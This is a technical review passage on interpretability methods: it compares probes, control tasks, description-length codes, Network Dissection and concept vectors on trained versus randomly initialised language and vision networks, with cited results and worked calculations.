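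Training the encoder made a larger difference in another study. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, probed ELMo, a widely used LSTM encoder, for the grammatical and semantic roles of words and phrases. For comparison, they also probed a version that kept the trained word layer but replaced all the weights above it with random orthonormal matrices. Probes on the word layer alone scored 75.4 on average, and probes on the full ELMo scored 84.4. The random encoder did better than the word layer, but the learned weights accounted for more than 6 points of the 9-point gap, or over 70%.

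The difference from Wieting and Kiela's 1.7 points is probably due mostly to the tasks. A reader can often tell from the words alone whether a review is positive, but not who did what to whom.

Tenney and colleagues' other baseline was much harder to beat. It had no encoder and gave the probe only the word vectors of the target word and one neighbour on each side. This closed 72% of the gap between the word layer and the full ELMo, and two neighbours on each side closed 79%. So the probe could get most of what ELMo added from nearby words, if it learned how to combine them. The random encoder combined them without regard to the task, and did worse. ELMo's training mattered most over longer distances. When the probe had to label the relation between two words, its score with the full ELMo was only 7 points lower for words eight positions apart than for adjacent words, while its score with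 the random encoder fell rapidly with distance.

### Speech and transformers

A random LSTM helps a probe because it mixes each word with its recent context. Transformers mix their inputs differently, and Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) found in *Analyzing analytical methods* that this difference greatly affects the baseline. They probed two recurrent speech models, which are related to LSTMs, and one transformer speech model for phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. Earlier studies of phonemes in speech models had not reported results for untrained versions.

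One linear probe predicted the phoneme at a given moment from the activations at that moment. On the recurrent networks, it scored about the same before and after training. When these networks were untrained, it scored higher on the upper layers than on the lower ones, as though the network had built up a representation of phonemes layer by layer. On the untrained transformer, the scores stayed flat across layers, and training made a large difference.

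Chrupała and colleagues suggest that this is because a recurrent layer with random weights combines the current sound with the one just before it, and this local context helps identify a phoneme. A transformer layer uses attention, which takes a weighted combination of all positions. With random weights, this blends the whole utterance together, and adding layers does not help.

A second probe predicted which phonemes occurred in a whole utterance from activations averaged over time. Training made a clear difference in all three models. In the untrained recurrent networks, the activations averaged out to roughly zero, so they gave the probe little information. The same recurrent network can therefore show a small or a large gain from training, depending on whether the researcher probes single moments or whole utterances. Chrupała and colleagues recommend using more than one method and always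 running each one on an untrained network as well.

Text transformers fit this account. *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape* (2023) applies Tenney and colleagues' type of probe to a model similar to BERT. The average score was 95.3 with trained weights and 73.1 with random ones. For parts of speech, the scores were 97.9 and 69.9, so training added 28 points, compared with 3 for Zhang and Bowman's LSTMs. The untrained transformer also scored well below the roughly 90% that Zhang and Bowman got on newspaper text by guessing each word's most common tag. The data sets differ, but the random layers seem to have made it hard for the probe to identify even the words themselves.

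The broadest replication is by Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023), in *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*. They built 247 tasks in 42 languages, such as reading the case of a German noun or the tense of an English verb, most with 2,000 training sentences. For multilingual BERT, the average accuracies were:

- 90.4% with trained weights
- 73.5% with trained word vectors and random layers above them
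- 67.0% with random weights throughout
- 41.0% for guessing the commonest answer

A second model, XLM-RoBERTa, gave almost the same pattern. An untrained transformer therefore does far better than guessing and achieves more than half of the trained model's lead over guessing. But unlike the untrained LSTMs in 2018, it does not come close to matching its trained version.

The probes also used less information from the untrained transformers than from the LSTMs. Hiding the neighbouring words or shuffling the sentence changed the scores on the random transformers by less than one point, so the probes relied almost entirely on the identity of the target word. Adding random layers to multilingual BERT's trained word vectors lowered the score from about 80% to 73.5%.

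Acs and colleagues decided not to use random models as baselines because a probe on a random model picks up word identity and not grammar. Such a baseline is still useful for showing how much of a task can be solved from word identity. If word identity alone gives 67%, then the 90.4% does not measure knowledge of grammar alone.

More recent models show a similar gap, although the newest test is not a grammar probe. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features that can be read directly from individual dimensions of a transformer's activations. The score is the chance that an example with the feature ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Qwen 3.5-4B scored 0.801 trained and 0.608 untrained, Gemma 3-4B 0.763 and 0.603, and Mistral 7B 0.844 and 0.679. Of 175 features, none reached the 0.75 threshold in the untrained Qwen or Gemma, and 11 did in the untrained Mistral. The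 researchers attribute the untrained models' above-chance scores to similarities between input vectors that the random layers preserve. They drew random weights only once for each model, so it is unclear how much the untrained scores would vary.

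## Is the score due to the network or to the classifier?

A comparison with an untrained network changes the activations but keeps the labels. Hewitt and Liang instead kept the trained network and made the labels arbitrary. If a probe can also learn labels that have nothing to do with grammar, its success on grammatical labels may be due more to the probe than to the network.

### An arbitrary tag for every word

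Their control task for parts of speech randomly assigns one of 45 tags to each word in the vocabulary of a collection of newspaper text, weighted by how common the tags really are. Each word keeps its tag wherever it occurs. If "table" draws the tag for adverbs, it counts as an adverb in every sentence of the training and test data.

Unlike a probe trained on shuffled labels, a probe trained on the control task can do well on held-out examples, because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. The probe has to recognise the word from the activations and recall its tag. Grammar is no help. Hewitt and Liang define

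selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control task.

They tested several probes on the first of the two LSTM layers in ELMo. The figures are percentages.

| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the arbitrary ones, so nearly all of its extra capacity went into memorising. Even the linear probe memorised a lot. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, did not reliably make the probes more selective.

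Low selectivity does not always mean that a probe is bad or that the network lacks the concept. For the task of finding which word another word depends on, the control gives each word one of three arbitrary rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3 on the real task and 93.0 on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. Yet it was more accurate on the real task than the simpler probe, which scored 89.0. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) probed two Pythia language models at 19 points in their training for two properties of dependency trees. They found that selectivity was negative throughout but rose steadily. The control was easier than the real task because its labels depended only on the word, while the real labels depended on the whole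 sentence.

Selectivity can also be low because the real labels depend almost entirely on the word. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 language models for the base form of a word ("walk" for "walked"). In the early layers, accuracy was between 0.8 and 1.0 but selectivity was close to zero. This is expected because a word's spelling nearly always determines its base form. Selectivity is therefore more useful for comparing probes or layers on one task than for comparing tasks.

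The control also has to match whatever the probe could memorise. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could exploit an activation's position in the chain of reasoning, so the control assigns arbitrary labels to positions instead of words. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) omits the control because no test word occurs in the training data, which leaves the probe nothing to memorise. Wang and colleagues kept the control for tasks of this kind, and its scores fell below zero, which made selectivity higher than the real score.

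### Layers and an untrained encoder

Selectivity reversed the order of ELMo's layers. Hewitt and Liang compared the two layers with each other and with an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's trained word vectors. These are the results for the linear probe:

| Activations | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
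| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Earlier researchers concluded from the accuracies that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggest instead that probes use the word's identity as a clue, and that this clue is easier to read from the first layer.

They apply the same reasoning to the untrained LSTM. A probe on ELMo's second layer is only 0.3 points more accurate than one on the untrained LSTM, which would suggest that ELMo learned almost nothing about parts of speech there. But the second-layer probe has less access to word identity, so they argue that it must be relying on something ELMo learned. This is plausible, but the selectivity figures are less direct evidence for it than they seem. The second layer leads the untrained LSTM by 10.8 points in selectivity, and 10.5 of those come from its lower score on arbitrary tags. The experiment mainly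 measured that words are harder to identify in the second layer. A probe there can still identify many of them, since it gets 65.2% of the arbitrary tags right.

### Can training add information?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the whole attempt to separate the network's knowledge from the probe's. They take probing to be an estimate of mutual information. For a label *T* and activations *R*,

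*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*),

where *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. Alain and Bengio's point about layers applies to the sentence *S* as well: *I*(*T*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *S*).

The second step is new. Suppose that no two sentences produce the same activations. Then the sentence can in principle be recovered from the activations. Recovering it is also a form of processing, so *I*(*T*; *S*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *R*). The two quantities must therefore be equal, which means BERT's activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

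This argument does not depend on training. Pimentel and colleagues remark that even random vectors would almost never be identical. An untrained network that gives every sentence different activations therefore also holds all the information, so training does not change the amount.

Earlier work assumed that different texts never produce the same activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved this for decoder-only transformers, the family that includes GPT-2. In these networks, the squared distance between two texts' final activations is a real-analytic function of the weights, which is a strong kind of smoothness. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that has no volume. For any two different texts, some choice of weights separates them, so the function isn't zero everywhere.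 Randomly drawn weights therefore have probability zero of giving both texts the same activations, and this remains true after training by gradient descent. The proof ignores rounding and requires smooth activation functions, which excludes the ReLU. In billions of comparisons on six language models, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two texts with the same activations.

Pimentel and colleagues also argue that the most accurate probe gives the best estimate of the remaining uncertainty, however complex the probe is, because a probe's loss can only overestimate that uncertainty. They see no reason to prefer selective probes. No probe can do better on the control task than a lookup table that returns a word's tag if the word was in the training data and the most common tag otherwise. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part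 of knowing a language.

The objection holds for information in the strict sense, but an experiment by Pimentel and colleagues shows that probes cannot measure that information reliably. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which supplies one fixed vector per word, in 11 languages. In theory, BERT cannot hold less information about parts of speech than the word alone. Yet their estimates for BERT were lower than those for fastText in six languages, by 4.2% of the total uncertainty in Turkish, even though they picked the best of 50 probes for each estimate. With a finite training set, the probes could not extract all the information present. For the relation between two words in a dependency tree, the estimates for BERT were higher in all 11 languages, by at most 12%. Pimentel and colleagues conclude by calling for a formal measure of how easily information can be extracted.

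Their own measure, the information BERT adds beyond the word alone, is closer to selectivity than the dispute suggests. According to *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), the two have very similar errors if both use cross-entropy, the loss that probes minimise in training. In tests on three languages, the two measures correlated only weakly, at 0.09 to 0.16, but the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same measure also correlated weakly with each other.

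When nothing limits the decoder, it can succeed even on an untrained network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied a method for showing that a network carries out a given algorithm. Researchers learn a map, which serves as the decoder, from activations to the algorithm's variables. They then swap the value of a variable between two inputs and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. With flexible nonlinear maps, the check succeeded 100% of the time on language models with random weights, in a task about which of two people in a sentence receives something. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough.

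### How cheaply can the labels be learned?

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) quantifies this kind of effort. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations for a set of examples, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible.

In the version called the online code, she sends the labels in portions. For the first portion, 0.1% of the data, she has no probe to help her, so each label costs log₂ *K* bits, where *K* is the number of possible labels. Alice and Bob then each train the same probe, with the same random seed, on the labels sent so far. She uses its predictions to compress the next portion, after which both retrain on the larger set, and so on, with the data roughly doubling each time. A label to which the current probe gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits. The total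 is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(*y* | *x*),

where *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first portion, the sum covers all later labels, and *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the portions before.

With 48 tags, each label in the first portion takes 5.6 bits to send. Later, a correct tag takes 0.15 bits if the probe assigned it a probability of 90%, and 6.6 bits if the probe assigned it 1%. The code is short if the probe becomes accurate after few examples. Zhang and Bowman had reduced the number of labels by hand, whereas the online code adds up the bits along the whole learning curve. Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights along with the labels, and got similar results.

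They first applied the codes to Hewitt and Liang's control task. On ELMo's word layer, which has no access to context, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the arbitrary ones. The higher score on arbitrary tags is not very surprising, since a word always keeps the same arbitrary tag, while its real tag can vary with the context. But the arbitrary tags took far more bits to send, at 302 kilobits against 173. Presumably a probe trained on some nouns can classify others with similar vectors, whereas it has to learn each arbitrary tag separately.

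The comparison with random weights used Tenney and colleagues' partly random ELMo, which keeps its trained word vectors. For the first layer, the table gives accuracies in per cent and online code lengths in kilobits.

| Task | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, trained | Code, word layer only | Code, random | Code, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 95.7 | 97.8 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
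| Dependency labels | 90.3 | 94.0 | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Types of phrase | 77.6 | 86.4 | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Who did what to whom | 84.4 | 91.9 | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Do two phrases refer to the same thing? | 90.7 | 92.9 | 60 | 65 | 51 |

The trained layers gave a shorter online code than the random layers on every task. The share of their saving over the word layer that needed training varied widely. Random layers achieved 62% of that saving for parts of speech and 68% for dependency labels, but only 12% for types of phrase and 9% for who did what to whom. For phrases that refer to the same thing, random layers gave a longer code than the word layer alone.

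Voita and Titov argue that code length separates trained from random networks better than accuracy does. For parts of speech, the accuracies differ by 2.1 points, while the random network's code is 53% longer. But this contrast arises partly from comparing accuracies instead of error rates. The random network's error rate is 4.3%, nearly twice the trained network's 2.2%. Across all seven of their tasks, the random network's error rate is 1.25 to 1.95 times the trained network's, and its code is 1.27 to 1.90 times as long, so the relative differences are about the same size.

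A better argument for using code length is that it is more stable than accuracy. Changing the random seed could reverse which of ELMo's two layers had the higher accuracy, but the first layer always had the shorter code. Across ten probe designs on the word layer, accuracy was sometimes higher for the real tags and sometimes for the arbitrary ones, but the real tags always had the shorter code. Code length can still mislead, though. On the task of recognizing phrases that refer to the same thing, the variational code for the second layer was shorter with random weights (54.3 kilobits) than with trained ones (56.8).

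### Do control tasks measure only the probe?

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks so that only the probe could learn them. *Probing via Prompting* casts doubt on this. To avoid using a separate classifier, Li, Cotterell and Sachan trained 200 artificial input vectors, placed before the text, that lead GPT-2 itself to output the tag. Accuracy was 94.3% on the trained GPT-2. On a GPT-2 with all its weights reset, it was 13.1%, hardly better than always choosing the most common tag (12.6%), so by that test prompting learned almost nothing by itself.

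The control task gave the opposite result. Prompting got 74.5% of the arbitrary tags right on the trained GPT-2, for a selectivity of 19.8, the lowest of the three methods tried. Selectivity was 40.8 for a linear probe and 24.4 for a probe with a hidden layer.

To find out why, the researchers also ran the control task on the reset GPT-2. Accuracy on the arbitrary tags dropped from 74.5% to 7.7% for prompting, from 69.6% to 45.7% for the probe with a hidden layer, and from 48.8% to 35.8% for the linear probe. The labels and methods were the same, so the control score must depend on the network too. A probe has to identify a word from its activations before it can assign the right tag, and some activations make this easier than others. The prompting result alone would be weak evidence, because the trained vectors work through the whole network and random weights may prevent them from learning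 anything, but the two ordinary probes do not have this problem.

Training does not always make words easier to identify. It made them harder to identify in ELMo, and Wang and colleagues found that control scores in Pythia hardly changed between the first training step and the last. GPT-2 may differ from ELMo because the reset GPT-2 had random word vectors, while the untrained LSTM did not. The contrast with Pythia is harder to explain. The GPT-2 probes had only one pass through their training data, which may have been too little for the untrained network, but neither study tested that.

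### Combining the two controls

The control score depends on the network, so it is worth running both label sets on both networks. The table shows the results for GPT-2, using the probe with a hidden layer, and for ELMo's second layer, using the linear probe.

| | Real tags | Arbitrary tags |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained network** | GPT-2 94.0, ELMo 96.6 | GPT-2 69.6, ELMo 65.2 |
| **Untrained network** | GPT-2 47.9, ELMo 96.3 | GPT-2 45.7, ELMo 75.7 |

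The top left cell is the score to explain. The top right measures how well the probe can recognise words in the trained network and memorise a tag for each. The bottom left is the probe's score on the real labels without the training, although ELMo still has its trained word vectors. Comparing it with the bottom right helps to explain that score. For GPT-2, the two bottom cells are almost equal, so the probe on the untrained network may be doing little more than recognising words and recalling their usual tags. For ELMo, the probe on the untrained network scores 20.6 points higher on the real tags, probably because words with similar trained vectors tend to share a part of speech.

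Barez and colleagues recommend both controls. With random labels alone, one can't tell whether a score is due to training. The untrained LSTM's selectivity of 20.6 would look respectable to someone who didn't know that its weights were random. Comparing against an untrained network addresses this, but doesn't show how the probe gets its score. ELMo's second layer and the untrained LSTM differ by 0.3 points on the real tags, and only their 10.5-point difference on the arbitrary tags suggests that the probe may be using different information in each.

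## Do units and concept vectors in untrained vision networks look meaningful?

A probe learns from labelled examples how to combine units, sometimes thousands of them, and it could memorise the labels. Network Dissection avoids this risk because it tests one unit at a time without training a classifier. But a unit may match a concept only because both correlate with something basic, such as brightness or fine texture, and an untrained network can respond to those too.

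### Could a unit pass by luck?

Bau and colleagues assembled 63,305 images with labels for 1,197 concepts in six categories: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels mark exact pixels, but texture and scene labels apply to whole images. For each unit, they marked the regions where its activations were in the top 0.5% across all the images, then computed the unit's dissection score, also called intersection over union (IoU), for every label.

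Each unit gets the name of its best-scoring concept and counts as a detector if that score is above 0.04. Many units can share a name, so Bau and colleagues mainly report the number of different concepts with at least one detector, which they call the number of unique detectors.

Suppose that a unit's activations have nothing to do with the image. Its marked regions cover a share *q* = 0.005 of the total area, and a label covers a share *c*. On average, the two overlap on a share *qc*, so the score is about

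*qc* / (*q* + *c* − *qc*).

This cannot exceed *q*, because the denominator is at least *c*. A label that covers a tenth of the area gives 0.0048, and one that covers all of it gives 0.005. The threshold is eight times that maximum.

Bau and colleagues score each concept only on images that have labels of the same category, which complicates the calculation slightly. Only about a tenth of the images have texture labels. If all of a unit's strongest activations fell on these images, they would cover about 5% of the images' area. Even then, a unit that did not distinguish between the 47 textures would score only about 0.015 for a typical texture. A unit that scores above 0.04 is therefore almost certainly responding to something correlated with the concept, whether or not the network is trained.

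A unit that passes Network Dissection's threshold, an intersection-over-union score of 0.04, may still be a poor detector. If the unit's marked regions and the labeled regions cover equal areas, a score of 0.04 requires only 7.7% of each to overlap, so more than nine tenths of the unit's strongest activations can fall outside the labeled regions. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested units that Network Dissection had identified as object detectors in two trained networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. As classifiers of whole images, the units missed many examples of their object and raised many false alarms.

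No unit can reach the threshold of 0.04 for a very common colour. Every pixel has a colour label, but a unit's marked regions cover only 0.5% of pixels. If a colour covers more than 12.5% of all pixels, even a unit that responds only to that colour scores below 0.005/0.125 = 0.04. A network may therefore have units that respond only to a very common colour, even if none of them count as detectors for it.

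### Grass, sky and stripes

Bau and colleagues included an untrained version of AlexNet, an early network for classifying photographs. It comes last in their chart of networks ordered by number of unique detectors. The chart divides each network's detectors into the six categories, but they do not discuss the untrained network's result in the text.

They also published unit-by-unit results, including some for an AlexNet at many stages of learning to recognise places. One of these reports, MIT CSAIL's *166/384 units covering 20 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, covers the fourth convolutional layer after 1,108 training steps. At 256 images per step, the network had seen about 284,000 images, less than an eighth of its training set. Already 43% of the layer's units counted as detectors:

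| Category | Units | Commonest labels |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 88 | grass (42), sky (20), sea (13), tree (7) |
| Texture | 68 | banded (37), chequered (14), veined (6) |
| Scene | 10 | broadleaf forest (6) |
| Colour, material or part | 0 | – |

More than half of the detectors count as object detectors, but their seven labels are grass, sky, sea, tree, field, plant and ceiling, none of which is a compact thing such as a car or a lamp. Most of these fill large areas with a fairly uniform colour and texture, so a unit could match them by detecting colour and texture rather than objects. The table shows that nearly half of a layer's units can pass after very little training, but not how many would pass with random weights alone, because the network had already begun training.

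Later in training, the variety of concepts grew much more than the number of detectors. Between steps 12,164 and 2,400,818, the fifth layer went from 88 detectors to 99, while the number of concepts they covered rose from 29 to 61 (MIT CSAIL, *88/256 units covering 29 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* and *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*). The share of units that count as detectors is therefore a weak sign of learning. In the fifth layer it ended at 39%, slightly below the fourth layer's share after 1,108 steps.

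According to Bau and colleagues, object and part detectors began to emerge in the fifth layer at about 10,000 steps. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) followed individual units through training. Two units that first matched "road" later matched "car" and "airplane". An early unit could match "road" by responding to flat grey surfaces, which also surround most cars and many aeroplanes. The change of label may therefore exaggerate how much the unit changed.

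The training task affected which detectors appeared. Networks that learned from unlabelled images, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network that learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour. All but one of these networks had the same basic architecture, so the differences are good evidence that training shapes the units.

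### Rotating the units

Bau and colleagues tested whether single units in a trained AlexNet are more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures of units. They multiplied the activations *f* of the 256 units in its fifth layer by a random rotation matrix *Q*, so that each new "unit" was a weighted sum of all the old ones. Network dissection found 80% fewer unique detectors in the rotated layer. This suggests that concepts are not spread evenly over all directions in activation space, because single units would then be no more meaningful than the mixtures.

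Rotation does not remove any information. The next layer can undo it by multiplying by the transpose of *Q*, and a linear probe gives the same answers on both versions, since

*w*·*f* = (*Qw*)·(*Qf*).

Zhou and colleagues confirmed this by retraining the top layers of an AlexNet, which reached 51.9% accuracy on the original activations and 51.7% on the rotated ones. They also repeated the rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on places and one on objects, and the number of unique detectors clearly dropped in both.

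Training therefore changed the individual units in a way that a probe cannot detect. The rotated layer is also a useful baseline because it keeps everything the network learned except how its directions line up with the units.

If a layer's random weights come independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, rotating its weighted sums before the ReLU is equivalent to drawing new weights from the same distribution. On average, then, rotation cannot reduce the number of detectors in such a layer. A drop under rotation is therefore better evidence of training than the number of detectors itself, since even an untrained network may have some.

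The same reasoning suggests that Network Dissection should separate trained from untrained networks more sharply than probing does. A random layer may keep the information about a concept but spread it over many units. A probe can combine those units to recover the concept, while Network Dissection evaluates each unit separately.

A low dissection score doesn't show that a network has learned little. Bau and colleagues trained an AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training. This network was slightly more accurate than the standard version (50.5% against 50.0%) but had far fewer detectors. They suspect batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the activations.

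Some evidence also suggests that the names make sense to people. Zhou and colleagues showed raters the image patches that most strongly activated each unit. Among the fifth-layer units that raters found interpretable, 71% of the automatic names described most of the patches, compared with 91% of names written by people. In the first layer, only 37% of the automatic names did.

These tests don't show whether the network uses the unit. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) tested this by switching units off. Removing a unit that responded to beds barely affected a place-recognition network's overall accuracy, but made it much worse at recognizing scenes that involve beds.

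### Number units and face units

Neuroscience researchers have made a stronger claim, that some units in untrained networks respond to abstract categories much as neurons do in animals. In *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, Gwangsu Kim, Jang and colleagues (2021) presented images of 1 to 30 dots to an AlexNet with random weights. Their three sets of images controlled for different visual cues, such as dot size or total dot area.

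They selected number units with an analysis of variance, a statistical test that separates the effects of several factors. A unit qualified if its activation depended significantly on the number of dots (*p* < 0.01) but not significantly on the image set or on the combination of set and number. Fewer than one in ten units in the fifth convolutional layer qualified. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) had found a similar share, 9.6%, in a network trained to recognise objects.

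The layer has 43,264 units, counting each position in the image separately. If none of them responded to the number of items in an image, about 430 would still pass the first part of the test at the 1% level, and the other two parts would remove a few of those. The actual count was several times higher, which chance alone cannot easily explain.

Gwangsu Kim and colleagues explain the units by the way random layers combine their inputs. Some units respond more as the number of dots grows, and others respond less. A unit in the next layer that adds one of each kind can respond most to a number in between. For example, suppose one unit's activations for 2, 10 and 30 dots are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, and another's are 0.6, 0.5 and 0. Their sums are 0.7, 1.0 and 0.6, so the new unit responds most to 10 dots. Such units carry information about number without counting, and the researchers showed that a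 classifier could use them to judge which of two images had more dots.

In *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, a reply to the study by Nasr and colleagues, Xi Zhang and Xiaolin Wu (2020) had already criticised this way of selecting units. They argued that the sample of images was too small for so many units, and that the same flawed analysis would find number units in any randomly initialised network. Finding number units in untrained networks may therefore reveal something about innate abilities, or it may show that the test is too easy to pass.

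The second part of the selection rule is weaker than the first because a unit passes if the test fails to find an effect of the image set, and a test on few images will miss many small effects. Using more images would make the number effect more certain, but it would also reveal more units that respond to dot size or area, which would no longer qualify. A better rule would limit how large the other effects may be.

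Even if number units exist before training, a trained network may not depend on them. Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023) trained a brain-inspired network to recognise numbers of objects and compared its units before and after. Training changed which numbers the units responded to most strongly, and removing the original number units did not stop the trained network from representing number. This weakens the idea that learning builds on the random units, at least in that network.

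Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) made a similar claim about faces in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded significantly more to face images than to images from each of several other categories. They found such units reliably in randomly initialised networks, and a classifier using them could distinguish faces from other objects.

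Baek and colleagues also found untrained units that were selective for various other objects, which makes it less likely that face-selective units need a special explanation. Images of any category differ from other images in shape, contrast and layout, and some of the tens of thousands of random filters will respond to those differences.

Statistical selectivity is also much weaker than detection. Suppose a unit's average activation is a third of a standard deviation higher for 200 images of faces than for 200 images of chairs. The difference has *p* ≈ 0.001, but the unit responds more to a random face than to a random chair only about 59% of the time, where chance is 50%. A probe may still classify the images well by combining many such units.

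### What the test for concept vectors compares

A concept vector comes from a classifier trained on a network's activations, and the activations of a randomly initialized network may be enough to produce one. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced, adds a second step that checks whether the network's output depends on the concept's direction.

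Take the class "zebra" and the concept "striped". Let *a* be a layer's activations for one image, *h*(*a*) the score the network then gives to "zebra", and *v* the concept vector for "striped". The derivative

∇*h*(*a*)·*v*

is positive if a small step towards "striped" would raise the score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which it is positive.

The concept vector depends on which random images the classifier learned to separate from the striped ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random images each time. They then use a *t*-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. The method's public code compares the concept's scores with scores from vectors that separate one batch of random images from another.

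The test uses only the trained network. It can show that striped images give a more consistent result than arbitrary images, but not that training is the reason, because an untrained network could also pass.

To see why, suppose that the layers above *a* are linear and have random weights. The gradient ∇*h* is then the same for every image, say (1, −0.5). If *v* = (0.6, 0.8), the derivative is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for every zebra image, so the TCAV score is 1. Another batch of random images might give *v* = (0.65, 0.76) and a derivative of 0.27, which again gives a score of 1. If stripes are easy to decode from the random activations, *v* will change little between runs, and the effect will be highly significant even though the network is untrained. In real networks the upper layers are nonlinear, so the scores would usually be less extreme, but they could still be consistent without any training.

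A comparison with only one untrained network could also mislead. Flipping the sign of all the random weights that lead to the "zebra" output gives an equally likely network, in which a TCAV score of 1 becomes 0. Across many untrained networks, the scores average 0.5, but a single network's score may be close to 0 or 1. It is therefore better to compare the trained network's score with the spread of scores from many untrained ones. If the link between stripes and zebras comes from training, it should also keep its sign when researchers retrain the network from different random weights.

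*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) shows that the variance of a concept vector falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random images. Using ten times as many images therefore reduces the typical deviation by a factor of about three. This result covers only the variation that comes from sampling images for a fixed network, and a vector from an untrained network can also be stable.

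A stable vector can also represent more than its concept. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, found that concept vectors can be inconsistent between layers, mix several concepts and depend on where the concept appears in the image. For instance, if most striped examples are outdoor photographs, the vector for "striped" may partly represent "outdoors". This problem would remain in a network with random weights, because it comes from the labelled examples.

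### Randomising the network instead of the images

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) made weight randomisation a standard test of explanations. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered for a network's decision. The researchers replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the resulting maps with the originals. If a map depends on what the network learned, it should change as the weights are randomised.

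Randomizing the network's upper layers changed the maps produced by simple gradients and by Grad-CAM, a method that weights a layer's activation maps by their effect on the output. It left the maps from guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, much the same. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no training. People had found them convincing because they showed the outlines of the right object.

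In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network may fit its training set perfectly, but it has learned no real relation between images and labels.

Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that randomisation tests that replace only the upper layers' weights leave the activations below intact. A channel with large activations is likely to have a large influence on the output whatever the weights above it, so even a good explanation may change only partly. They also show that an uninformative map can easily pass the test. The test is better at detecting explanations that ignore the weights than at ranking explanations that depend on them.

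In *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019) used linear classification and regression to study concepts in the intermediate layers of networks. They compared networks that generalise well with networks that had memorised random labels or had randomised parameters. They concluded that networks that generalise still tend towards simple solutions even when researchers deliberately introduce irregularities.

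The memorising network is a useful baseline alongside the untrained one because it has the same architecture as the normal network and was trained on the same images. If a concept is equally decodable from both trained networks, then learning the correct labels was not necessary to make it decodable, even if it is less decodable from an untrained network.

### Do units represent human concepts?

In a review, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Timo Freiesleben (2023) concludes that the evidence is against the common view that networks store human concepts in individual units. That view also holds that networks must develop human concepts to perform complex tasks. Freiesleben accepts that networks may learn human concepts, along with others that people do not have.

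The way Network Dissection works supports much of this criticism. A unit can pass even when most of its strongest activations fall outside the labelled regions, and the best of 1,197 labels may describe the unit only roughly. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method also cannot find a concept that is missing from its list or that several units represent together.

The 80% drop under rotation is strong evidence that training makes units line up with named concepts more closely than random directions in the same space do. That can be true even if no unit represents a concept well, so the rotation result is compatible with Freiesleben's conclusion.

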